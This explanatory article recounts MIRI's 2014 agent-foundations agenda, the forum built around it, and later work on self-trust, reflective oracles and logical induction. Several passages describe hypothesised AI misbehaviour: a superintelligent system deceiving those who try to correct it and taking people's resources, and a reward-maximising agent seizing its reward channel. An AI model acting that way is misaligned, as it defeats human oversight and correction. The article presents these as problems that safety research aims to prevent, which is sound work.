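# The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and MIRI's 2014 technical agenda

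## What did the 2014 agenda ask, and how was the forum built around it?

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum was a website for mathematical research on how to make highly capable artificial agents safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, opened it to the public in March 2015, and the AI Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018. Its topics came from a technical agenda that MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein had published in December 2014. This kind of work, now called agent foundations, uses idealized models to study what it would mean for an agent to learn, decide and trust well while being part of the world it acts on. The forum's posts are still available on the Alignment Forum and on LessWrong, the group blog that many of its first contributors came from.

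Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under another name, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. He soon decided that intelligence alone would not make such a system good, and the institute turned to the problem of aligning it with human values. The agenda and the forum both belong to the period from 2013 to 2018, which MIRI's own timeline describes as one of foundational mathematics.

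### The agenda's problems

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system far smarter than people would by default have reasons to take the resources people use and to deceive anyone who tried to correct it. The paper derives three challenges from this: designing an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers improve it, since the first version will contain mistakes.

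Four of the agenda's six topics are about reliable design, because Soares and Fallenstein found the most questions there that researchers could start on immediately. Of the other two, one is about error tolerance and one is about value learning. They name fourteen technical problems under these six topics, plus normative uncertainty, which they class as philosophical.

| Topic | Problem | The question |
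|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | Naturalized induction | What is the learning problem for an agent that its own environment contains and computes? |
| | Ontology identification | If the goals mention atoms, how does one find the atoms in a world model made of other parts? |
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | What procedure always picks out the best action open to a given agent in a given environment? |
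| | Logical counterfactuals | If a fixed algorithm chose differently from how it in fact chooses, what would follow for other algorithms? |
| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | How can a reasoner with limited powers of deduction approximate a probability distribution over complete theories of logic? |
| | Logical priors | What probabilities should such a reasoner give to logical sentences at the start? |
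| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about a smarter one without working out all its actions in advance? |
| | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent be very confident in agents that reason as it does, without paradoxes of self-reference? |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | What sort of reasoning takes into account that the reasoner may be incomplete and dangerously flawed? |
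| | Utility indifference | Can an agent switch preferences on demand and yet have no incentive to cause or prevent the switch? |
| | Domesticity | How can one safely give an agent an incentive to have little impact? |
| Value learning | Multi-level world models | How can a system build world models from sense data in which it can then locate the things its goals mention? |
| | Ambiguity identification | How can a system detect the dimensions of value that its training data leave out? |
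| | Operator modeling | How can a system model its operator accurately, as part of the world, and extract the operator's preferences? |
| | Normative uncertainty | What ought one to do when one is uncertain what one ought to do? |

Naturalized induction is an example of the kind of answer they wanted. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an idealized learner that receives one bit at a time from its environment and must predict the next. It treats every computable environment as possible and gives simpler ones more weight. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the problem to a learner that also acts and collects reward, and called the ideal solution AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, but the definition is exact. Soares and Fallenstein object that it puts the agent outside the world, connected to it only by a channel. A real machine runs on the world's physics and can tamper with its own inputs, and an agent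 that maximizes a reward it reads off a channel has a strong incentive to take control of that channel. So they ask for an equivalent of Solomonoff's definition for an agent inside its environment, which would specify which environments count as possible, which count as simple, and how to score the agent.

The other topics under reliable design also begin where a standard theory assumes something false about real machines. Ordinary probability theory assumes that anyone who knows which Rube Goldberg machine is in a box also knows where the ball will come out, although working that out may take far too long. Ordinary decision theory compares what would happen under each available action, but a deterministic agent will only take one of them. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it cannot cause the copy to cooperate, yet the two will always make the same choice.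 An agent that reasons causally ignores that link and defects. A self-improving agent cannot compute everything a smarter successor will do, because an agent that could would already be as smart as the successor.

### The case for theory first

Soares and Fallenstein base much of their case for starting with theory on an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Poe knew of Charles Babbage's calculating machine and saw how gears could do algebra, where each step necessarily follows from the one before. He concluded that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible moves and replies and work backwards from the ends. Nobody can build the full tree, but a programmer who has the idea,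 as Poe did not, knows what a practical chess program has to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence still lacked a comparable idealized solution.

The 2014 agenda also gives a reason to distrust testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that a genetic algorithm given the task of making an oscillator had turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found that solution in a simulation that included only the parts that looked relevant. If a simple search process can do this, good behaviour in a test environment is weak evidence about what a superintelligent system will do outside it.

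This argument does not quite show that the theory must come first. Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many fields the application came before the theory, and that the foundations might well emerge from ordinary AI research. They argue that one should not rely on this where mistakes can kill people. They add that rough methods, such as causal reasoning about actions, might be enough to build a powerful system but not an aligned one, in which case nothing would ensure that the theory was developed in time.

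They chose topics with the same worry in mind. They wanted problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that were more relevant to alignment than to capability. They left out program verification because it already had an active research community. They left out computer vision because a capable machine would have its own incentive to improve its vision. People can leave that work to the machine, but they can't leave corrigibility to a machine that has incentives to deceive them.

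MIRI released the agenda on 23 December 2014, and MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* lists six supporting papers, one per topic. MIRI's web page for the package, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, dates the overview 2014 but all six supporting papers 2015. MIRI gave the overview the same title as this page in July 2016, to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning. In the renamed version, Soares and Fallenstein call the value learning section "Value Specification".

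### From a mailing list to a public forum

The forum grew out of a closed email group on decision theory. In the welcome post *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explains that many early users came from that group or had written on LessWrong, and that MIRI wanted a place for serious mathematical collaboration that newcomers could find and join. MIRI also wanted some distance from LessWrong, because academics sent there for the decision theory came back asking why the same site had posts on polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

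Fallenstein, Alice Monday and Elliott Jin wrote the forum's code. At first only a few veterans of the mailing list could post. When MIRI launched the forum publicly on 18 March 2015, it had been "privately active for several months", so it began near the date of the agenda. MIRI highlighted eight existing posts in the launch notice. Judging by their titles, half are about decision theory, which fits the forum's origins. The others include Fallenstein's post on utility indifference and Paul Christiano's on stable self-improvement.

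LaVictoire's welcome post follows the agenda closely. It lists six topics, each linked to its supporting paper: decision theory, logical uncertainty, reflective world-models, corrigibility, self-trust and Vingean reflection, and value learning. Shortly before the opening, the organizers showed members draft rules with three grades of relevance. The agenda's topics were definitely on-topic. Mathematical groundwork for self-modifying agents, abstract properties of goal systems and tractable models of MIRI's problems were generally on-topic. The bottom grade covered recent advances in AI and machine learning, existential risk, effective altruism, human rationality, mathematical logic and philosophy of mind. Members could raise these only in connection with something more relevant.

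The six topics were used to decide what belonged on the forum. There is no sign that the forum was also divided into sections by topic, as neither the draft rules nor the welcome post provides for this.

The organizers borrowed their approach to membership from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, whose founders had advised them. Anyone could sign in with a Facebook account and submit a link to work posted elsewhere. At first only members could see the link. After one Like from a member, other members could reply to it, and after two, the public could see it. Someone who had linked to a few good pieces of their own would be invited to join, with the right to post, comment and Like. The organizers described the arrangement as a transparent box, in which outsiders could watch the conversation and members controlled who came in.

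A newcomer reading the forum still had to find the threads on a given problem, so LaVictoire promised summary posts called forum digests. Three existed by 22 March. Jessica Taylor wrote one on reflective oracle machines, which are idealized devices for reasoning about programs that reason about each other. Fallenstein covered corrigibility and related ideas about control, and LaVictoire covered updateless decision theory and the logic of provability. LaVictoire's list from that day includes no digest on logical uncertainty or value learning.

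### The dispute over scope

LaVictoire announced the forum on LessWrong in *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), and readers there objected to the rules almost at once. The first version of the welcome post barred "recent advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning" and anything that nobody could yet usefully formalize. One reader thought the formalization rule would shut out the informal work that has to come before a formal model, and would encourage "cargo cult formalization". Another expected the ban on recent advances to drive away AI researchers sympathetic to safety. A third asked what the rules meant for existing designs without a unified formal model, called the forum an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and declined to take part.

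LaVictoire reworded the rule to ban "general advances" instead of recent advances, and "non-technical philosophizing" instead of whatever resisted formalization. Both bans now exempted work directly applied to a more relevant area. The concession was mostly in the wording. The forum would still be for groundwork that could hold up against smarter-than-human AI, and people who wanted to discuss the latest techniques could do so elsewhere.

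The reader who had refused to join stayed to argue about method, mostly with a commenter who was working for MIRI while taking a master's degree in AI. The reader said that recommendation engines were already showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics, and that even a simple engine that respected its creators' values would be a step forward and might teach the theorists something. The MIRI commenter agreed that value learning on that scale would be on topic, as would a post on whether deep learning can learn human values, so the rule was looser in practice than its wording suggested.

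They disagreed more seriously about whether it helps to solve a problem for a computer with unlimited power. The MIRI commenter proposed designing a safe agent around Solomonoff's ideal predictor first, then asking whether deep learning or another practical method predicts well enough to replace it. The commenter argued that safety should be easier to achieve with unlimited computing power, and that if nobody can solve that problem, it is hard to say much about the practical one. The critic called the first claim trivially true but doubted the second, arguing that real general intelligence would probably be a hodgepodge of special-purpose techniques and that a proof about something like AIXI might have no bearing on it. The MIRI commenter replied that one can reason about a component from the criteria it meets without knowing how it meets them, much as a programmer can use a machine learning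 algorithm without knowing how the compiler treats it.

I think the critic had the better argument about the history. The MIRI commenter offered Alan Turing as someone who worked out the theory before general-purpose computers existed, but other readers pointed out that Babbage had designed such a machine a century earlier and that Konrad Zuse built a working one for practical use. On AIXI, the MIRI side had a stronger reply than it used. The critic said AIXI had shown that the pure theory of general intelligence is "dead simple" and that all the difficulty lies in practice. The commenter answered that it would be very nice if the same were true of *friendly* AI. But nobody could write down a safe agent even with infinite computing power, so part of the difficulty had to lie outside engineering.

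The critic expected the first artificial general intelligence in 10 to 15 years, between 2025 and 2030, and asked whether MIRI would have practical results by then. The MIRI commenter thought it fairly unlikely to arrive that soon, but admitted having no good way to produce partial solutions in case it did. Another reader gave a median estimate near 2070.

### The Alignment Forum and "Embedded Agency"

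By 2018 the forum's narrow scope had become one of the reasons to replace it. The LessWrong team, which took over after some months of discussion with the people running the forum, said that the old site was hard to maintain and that new researchers found it hard to get started there. The team also said that agent foundations had become one of several approaches to alignment, and that its researchers needed to talk with people working on the others. The new AI Alignment Forum ran on LessWrong's code, copied every post to LessWrong, and drew its 50 to 100 members from places such as OpenAI and DeepMind as well as MIRI. The team asked 34 people invited to the trial version to rate what they wanted to read on a scale from 1 to 5. Theoretical work of MIRI's sort averaged 4.4, and machine learning work, which the 2015 rules had treated as peripheral, averaged 4.2.

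When the site left its trial phase, MIRI announced a series of posts there by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski that restated MIRI's own research problems. The series was called "Embedded Agency", after the idea that an agent is part of its world and much smaller than it. The paper version, *Embedded Agency* (2019), groups the problems under four headings instead of the agenda's six topics. Decision theory keeps its name. Embedded world-models covers the agenda's realistic world models and logical uncertainty, as well as multi-level models, which the agenda had placed under value learning. Vingean reflection is now part of robust delegation, the problem of handing a task to an agent one cannot fully check. The last heading, subsystem alignment, is about keeping an agent's parts from working against it or each other, and none of the agenda's fifteen problems corresponds to it.

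So the regrouping changed the categories more than the problems in them. The bibliography of *Embedded Agency* on MIRI's site still includes the agenda's supporting paper on logical uncertainty and two of the sources that Soares and Fallenstein had used for naturalized induction and ontology identification.

### What became of the work at MIRI

In 2017 MIRI's leaders, worried that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon, started a second line of research that involved much more engineering. By December 2020 Soares judged that it had "largely failed". The agent foundations team continued at the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. He wrote that the field was very unlikely to make progress fast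 enough to prevent human extinction. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in the fall of 2023, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage over the longer term and that its experience in agent foundations could inform safety standards. A reader objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader compared them to physicists who all believed in the ether and also looked stuck until Einstein.

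The team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time. The leadership considered refocusing the team or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's financial umbrella, but decided against both. Garrabrant and others continued as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of that year on the decision process and then on looking for grants and jobs.

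In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that understanding these problems would help whether smarter-than-human systems came in ten years or in a hundred. Ten years later, Soares decided to stop because time was short. The critic on LessWrong asked the right question about the schedule, but MIRI's record offers little support for the critic's remedy, since the engineering push also disappointed MIRI's leaders.

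Since then MIRI has worked mainly for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI (2025) mentions "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" alongside its communications and governance teams. MIRI's quarterly newsletter of June 2026, *Announcing* (2026), covers a news channel, media appearances and six governance papers, but nothing on agent foundations. In November 2026, MIRI's *Research* page put governance first and described alignment as a fairly small part of the institute's activities. It still presented three older alignment papers, including *Corrigibility*, a supporting paper of the 2014 agenda.

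## Can an agent trust a smarter successor that reasons as it does?

Soares and Fallenstein thought people were more likely to build a generally intelligent system that went on to improve itself or create something smarter than to specify a superintelligent system directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system judged its successor. Engineers could use existing verification techniques to make sure a "smart" military drone obeys its rules of engagement. An AI general that runs a whole war is harder to check, because it will come up with strategies nobody has listed in advance.

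An agent cannot work out in advance what a smarter successor will do, so it has to rely on abstract facts about how the successor chooses. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not allow for this kind of abstract reasoning. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the agenda's supporting paper on the subject, therefore recommends studying agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. Real agents are unlikely to act on proofs alone, but Fallenstein and Soares considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

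### The Löbian obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with two parts. A suggester, which may be clever but nobody fully trusts, proposes an action along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of a safe default, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action; otherwise it takes the default. As long as everything the proof system proves is true, the agent never chooses an action with lower expected utility than the default.

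Now suppose that the suggester proposes building a successor of the same design. The agent needs a proof that this is at least as good as its default, and the natural argument goes like this:

1. By inspecting the successor's source code, the agent proves that the successor will either take its own default action or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. The agent also proves that a successor that always took its default would do at least as well as the agent's own default.
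3. So the agent only has to show that the successor's other actions are as good as the successor's default. It knows that each of them will come with a proof.
4. To get from "there is a proof that this action is good enough" to "this action is good enough", the agent needs a general principle: if the successor's system proves P, then P.

People take the fourth step without noticing when they rely on a system they trust, but a proof system cannot take it about itself. When P is "0 = 1", the principle amounts to saying that the system is consistent. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

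Martin Löb proved a sharper result in 1955. If a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. So a system can prove that its own proofs of P are reliable only where it can prove P anyway. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then the system proves "if L is provable, then P", and it also proves that L is provable, so it proves P. P then follows from the theorem's assumption, "if P is provable, then P". This argument establishes "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. The system can carry out the argument itself, so it proves L, and therefore P.

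For the self-improving agent, the Löbian obstacle arises when P is the statement that the successor's possible actions are all at least as good as its default. If the agent adds the trust principle as an axiom, it can prove that the default is the worst option, and its verifier will approve anything. If it keeps to an ordinary system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it cannot finish the argument and rejects even an obviously safe successor.

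It also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares found a second difficulty with this design. By default the machine continues as a Gödel machine, and it cannot rule out that its proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent machine might approve any policy, including, by luck, the best one. So the machine can never prove that a change is strictly better than leaving itself alone.

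### Partial fixes and what they cost

Fallenstein and Soares use an example without proofs to argue that the problem is not just an artefact of formal logic. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. Its later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

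This is called the procrastination paradox. An agent that trusts its successors too much puts things off forever, but an agent needs some trust to build successors at all. An agent that uses plain ZFC does press the button, because it cannot prove that waiting is safe. The obstacle to trusting successors therefore also prevents endless delay, and a good solution has to remove the obstacle without bringing back the delay. An early attempt by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others to replace proofs with probabilities ran into the paradox in almost the same form.

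The simplest fix gives each successor a weaker proof system. T0 is ZFC, T1 is T0 plus the principle that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same principle about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6. But after seven rewrites the successor uses T0 and can't approve another this way. Each successor must also be a weaker reasoner than the agent that built it, which seems perverse when the aim was to build smarter ones.

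In 2013 Fallenstein found a more promising sequence of systems, in which each can trust the *next* one, so the rewrites can go on indefinitely. But the trust covers only statements of the form "for every number n, such and such holds", where a computer can check each case. If the environment is computable, one such statement is "for every number n, the AI does not destroy the world up to time n". Fallenstein and Soares extended this to agents that maximize a discounted sum of computable rewards, but they still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

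A forum post, *a simple model of the loebstacle*, tests whether agents could instead share one proof system. Each agent in an endless line can quit for 0 points, explode for −10, or continue for a small bonus plus whatever the next agent gets. They should all continue. Each agent goes through a list of actions and scores in a fixed order and takes the first action for which it can prove the score. If the next agent's list starts with exploding, the current agent may quit, even though the next one would not explode, because it cannot rule out that the proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system would prove anything, including that exploding scores well. If every agent's list provably starts with continuing, at a score low enough to be attainable, Löb's theorem leads them all to continue. Because the result depends so heavily on the order of the list, the post does not consider such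 arguments a robust foundation.

### Does anyone need to solve it?

In one of the forum's first posts, "Stable self-improvement as a research problem", Christiano argued that the question deserved less attention. In the blog version, Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. It can estimate the value of creating another agent just as it estimates anything else. If its estimates are not predictably too high or too low, it will value the successor correctly without a special theory of trust. The problem then becomes one case of reasoning under logical uncertainty, which researchers either have to understand anyway to build a human-level system or can leave to that system.

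Even a tiny risk per step could add up if self-improvement takes enough steps. Christiano thought that people who worried about this imagined billions of changes, when tens were more realistic. Ten improvements of 30 percent each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then it can redo the safety work better than its makers could. Earlier versions can also watch later ones run. He pointed out that people have no axiom of self-trust either. They trust themselves as far as experience has shown them to be reliable, and they change their minds when they learn something new. He would rather ask how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, which is a different question from the agenda's.

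Fallenstein conceded much of this in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2014), posted a month before the agenda came out. If people could build a first agent with human-level judgement, the right values and a clean design that they understood, then ten or twenty supervised improvements might well produce an agent able to work out safe self-improvement by itself. But Fallenstein doubted that anyone could be justifiably confident in that first agent, especially in its reasoning on problems unlike those in its tests. Fallenstein reports that Yudkowsky initially thought an agent that had proved fifty interesting theorems to the satisfaction of top mathematicians would probably keep its goals through an intelligence explosion. Fallenstein replied that such a test leaves out whole kinds of reasoning, and that people may cope with strange situations only because evolution selected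 them for robustness. Fallenstein saw formal proof as the only tool that offered justified confidence in untested cases, and so intended to keep using it for the critical decisions.

In the comments, Fallenstein also suggested a way around the obstacle for less ambitious systems. The theorem prover Milawa lets a user replace its proof checker, given a proof that the new checker accepts only what the old one would have accepted. This causes no paradox because the part of the program that makes the switch never changes, and the proofs need not cover it. A programming assistant could have a similar protected layer. An agent acting in the world could not rely on one, since it may need to change its whole architecture and nothing in its environment guarantees the layer's protection.

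Each side's argument depended on what it assumed about the first agent. Christiano's argument is sound if that agent is already a calibrated reasoner with our values, but Fallenstein was asking how anyone would know whether it is.

Patrick LaVictoire also replaced the question, proposing an experiment instead. His *Proposal* for modelling goal stability in machine learning starts with a learning algorithm that can adjust both its model and the criterion by which it scores the model. He expected some criteria to collapse into trivial ones that any model satisfies, and others to stay stable. A second algorithm would run the first many times on random samples of the data, score the results by the *original* criterion and keep the best, which would give the system a crude kind of foresight about changes to its goals. He would add developers' feedback later, to study whether the system accepts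 correction. One commenter pointed out that machine learning often does the reverse and looks for criteria that make the current model look bad, and objected that the proposal still assumes the initial criterion is the right one to optimize. LaVictoire asked for collaborators with a machine learning background and believed someone had submitted at least one grant proposal along these lines, but the thread contains no experimental results.

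### The reflection paper and its reviewers

Meanwhile Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar continued with proofs, and in 2015 they published a method for a theorem prover based on higher-order logic (HOL) to reason about its own proofs. The method builds a tower like the one from T0 to T7, whose height depends on how many inaccessible cardinals (very large infinite sets) one assumes. If a proof inside the modelled system needs n of these cardinals, the real system can conclude that the proved statement is true by assuming n + 1.

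Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was considering funding MIRI, collected one external and two internal reviews of this work in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (Open Philanthropy, 2016). The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that supported such towers to any depth in a general-purpose theorem prover, and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start a similar project. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not applied the method to their motivating example, a self-updating program, and had apparently not built a proof checker that could run inside HOL.

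The internal reviewers had more doubts about the problem than about the work. One agreed with Christiano and thought the difficulties would probably disappear for a reasoner that used probabilities and judged its own reliability from evidence, as people do. This reviewer expected that AI developers would have to train systems to reason well and test how reliable they were. The other reviewer called the work the most impressive they knew of from MIRI, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. They asked why someone who built a theorem-proving agent couldn't just give it enough reflection axioms for a large finite number of successors.

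Soares (2016) answered in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that the best available models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference, and that MIRI was studying the symptom to understand the cause. MIRI was not reluctant to pick a big number, but a finite tower treats only the symptom. He also argued that a heuristic approximating an unworkable method probably won't work well either. MIRI did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers, but hoped to push the verification community towards tools for self-modifying systems. Kumar's follow-up project was going slowly because HOL needed development first.

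Soares did agree with the first internal reviewer that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid analogous problems, and that developers would probably not be able to prove strong claims about their systems. He thought they disagreed about how hard it is to align a system that nobody understands in a principled way, and about whether basic research can change which kind of system comes first. Ten years later, the leading systems are trained, as the reviewer expected. That counts against formal proof as a route to safety, but it does not settle how far to trust a trained system's judgement of its successor.

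### Reflective oracles and naturalized induction

A second line of work on the forum used probability from the start to avoid paradox. It began with naturalized induction, the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. Solomonoff's predictor is guaranteed to be accurate only in computable environments. The predictor itself is not computable, so the guarantee does not cover an environment that contains it.

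Jessica Taylor's *Forum Digest* (posted as jessicata, 2015) explains how a reflective oracle avoids this problem. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

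A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the program would always output 1, and that would be wrong too. But the oracle can answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the one case where the rules allow a random answer.

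Forum members developed this idea in a series of posts. Fallenstein first used a logical truth predicate, and Christiano suggested in a comment that using programs instead would be simpler. Fallenstein then proved that oracles for programs always exist, but the first version gave awkward results for programs that never halt. A later version allowed somewhat arbitrary answers about such programs, which made it much easier to define a predictor like Solomonoff's. In one paper, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that agents who reason causally with such an oracle play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a second, Fallenstein, Taylor and Soares defined versions of Solomonoff's predictor and of AIXI that can treat themselves as part of the environment. By 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had also used these oracles on a problem in game theory.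 According to Soares, they found a large class of policies with the "grain of truth" property, roughly, that each player's initial beliefs give some weight to what the others will actually do.

This answers part of the agenda's question by giving a precise set of possible environments that can include the learner, and a way to favour the simple ones. It does not describe a device that anyone could build, and in 2019 *Embedded Agency* still listed the need for models "that fit within the modeled environment" among the obstacles. It also does not solve the reward channel problem raised in the agenda, because an AIXI that understands its place in the environment still has reason to seize control of its reward channel.

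Reflective oracles do not help with ontology identification either. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate that problem with a system that someone rates by how much diamond it leaves in its environment. The rater has to find carbon atoms in a world model that may be any program, but an oracle only gives the probability that a program outputs 1. Fallenstein's reply to Christiano mentions a related problem, "ontological crises", in which an agent's picture of the world changes so much that its goals no longer fit. Fallenstein says theorem-proving tests would miss this kind of reasoning and toy problems might cover it, but does not work on it further.

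### Trust without proofs

Recent work on self-trust is also based on probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They ask when a design "tiles", meaning that an agent with that design does not want to change it. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in.

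The first theorem follows almost immediately from how UDT 1.1 works. The agent chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation. If only outward behaviour affects the payoff, then for any policy that includes self-modification, another policy behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But an agent that fixes all its future actions in one calculation does not need to trust anyone, and the result sidesteps the Vingean principle.

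UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, so it has to predict its other choices and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too. Demski and colleagues could prove a second theorem with an assumption that rules out such failures, but they called that assumption bold and unjustifiable.

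The third theorem by Demski and colleagues comes closer to what the agenda wanted. The agent knows that it will later follow the UDT 1.0 rule, but not which action the rule will pick. Each self-modification can force only one later action, and the modification is worth the same as freely choosing that action. The forced action can be no better than the best one available, and the agent expects its own rule to do at least that well, so it has nothing to gain from the modification. This expectation is the weak point, because the agent must know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it is, like a chess player who knows the value of the next move before finding it. Demski and colleagues admit that this almost violates the Vingean principle.

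The third theorem also covers less than the original problem. The later choice uses the same prior and the same rule as the earlier one, so the theorem gives the agent a reason to leave itself alone, but not a reason to trust a better reasoner. Demski and colleagues present their results as mathematical sketches and conjecture that a modified form of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, could make the results more realistic. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent misjudge its later choices, provided its average error shrinks towards zero as it learns.

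## What did the forum settle about logical uncertainty, and what about decisions?

Demski and his co-authors want to base self-trust on probabilities, so their agents need sensible probabilities for mathematical claims they have not yet worked out, and nobody had a good way to assign these when the agenda came out. The agenda's Rube Goldberg machine illustrates the difficulty. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) trace the difficulty to the rule that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, every statement implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

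### Why the earlier priors failed

Soares and Fallenstein split the problem of logical uncertainty in two. The first question, which they called impossible possibilities, is what a limited reasoner should spread its probability over. The standard answer was complete and consistent theories, each of which settles every sentence as true or false. Nobody can fully check such a theory for consistency, but a reasoner can keep any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far and drop it on finding a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to approximate the ideal distribution this way.

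The second question was which logical prior, or starting probability distribution, to use. Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers, leaves some sentences undecided, so many complete theories extend it. A good prior has to give these theories together a probability above zero, and a computer has to be able to approximate the prior step by step.

Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive prior in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski proved that no computation can approximate it. One obstacle was a natural-sounding condition that the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, that a reasoner's confidence in "every number has this property" should approach certainty as it checks more and more cases. Sawin and Demski showed that a computable method cannot meet this condition if it also keeps an open mind about unproved sentences and satisfies a very weak form of consistency.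 Demski and Christiano had each proposed another prior, but Soares and Fallenstein found neither fully satisfactory and said it was not yet clear which properties were desirable or even possible.

### From the Benford test to a betting market

Scott Garrabrant started on the problem before he had any contact with MIRI. He recalls in his *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that he described his first proposal to Demski in December 2013, when he thought of him only as a smart person from the local LessWrong meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person trying to do the same thing. They dropped the proposal in 2014.

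Garrabrant then chose a narrower target, which was to assign probabilities to sentences that a proof would eventually settle, before the reasoner could have found the proof. As he explained on the forum, in a passage that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reprints, a common approach was instead to assume that the reasoner already knows everything provable and assign probabilities only to the undecidable sentences. His test case used the Ackermann numbers, which grow so fast that nobody can compute their leading digits. By Benford's law, about 30 percent of them should begin with a 1. An algorithm passes the Benford test if its probabilities for "the nth Ackermann number begins with a 1" approach that figure, and if it does equally well on any other sequence of sentences that looks random to every fast program.

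Garrabrant and his group took about six months to find an algorithm that passed the test, and he called the algorithm "really hacky and ugly". The organizers of a MIRI workshop in May 2015 set aside time for writing forum posts, and he began using posts to keep himself motivated. His forum series, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, defines the test formally. One post in the series describes a failed approach modelled on Solomonoff's predictor, which he included only because he found its failure surprising and instructive. *Benford Test with Gaps* mixes undecidable sentences into the sequence and proves that no algorithm can meet a slightly stronger version of the resulting requirement.

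By then Garrabrant had two algorithms with opposite strengths. His own did well on random-looking sentences, but its probability for any single sentence might never settle. Demski's prior settled on a consistent set of beliefs in the limit but did not do well on random-looking sentences along the way. Garrabrant spent about ten months trying to get both properties at once. In February 2016, while walking to work, he saw that both followed from one condition: no gambler who starts with finite wealth and sees the probabilities each day can win an unlimited amount by betting against them. The same day he and Jessica Taylor proved that such probabilities exist, using a continuity trick that Taylor recognized from reflective oracles.

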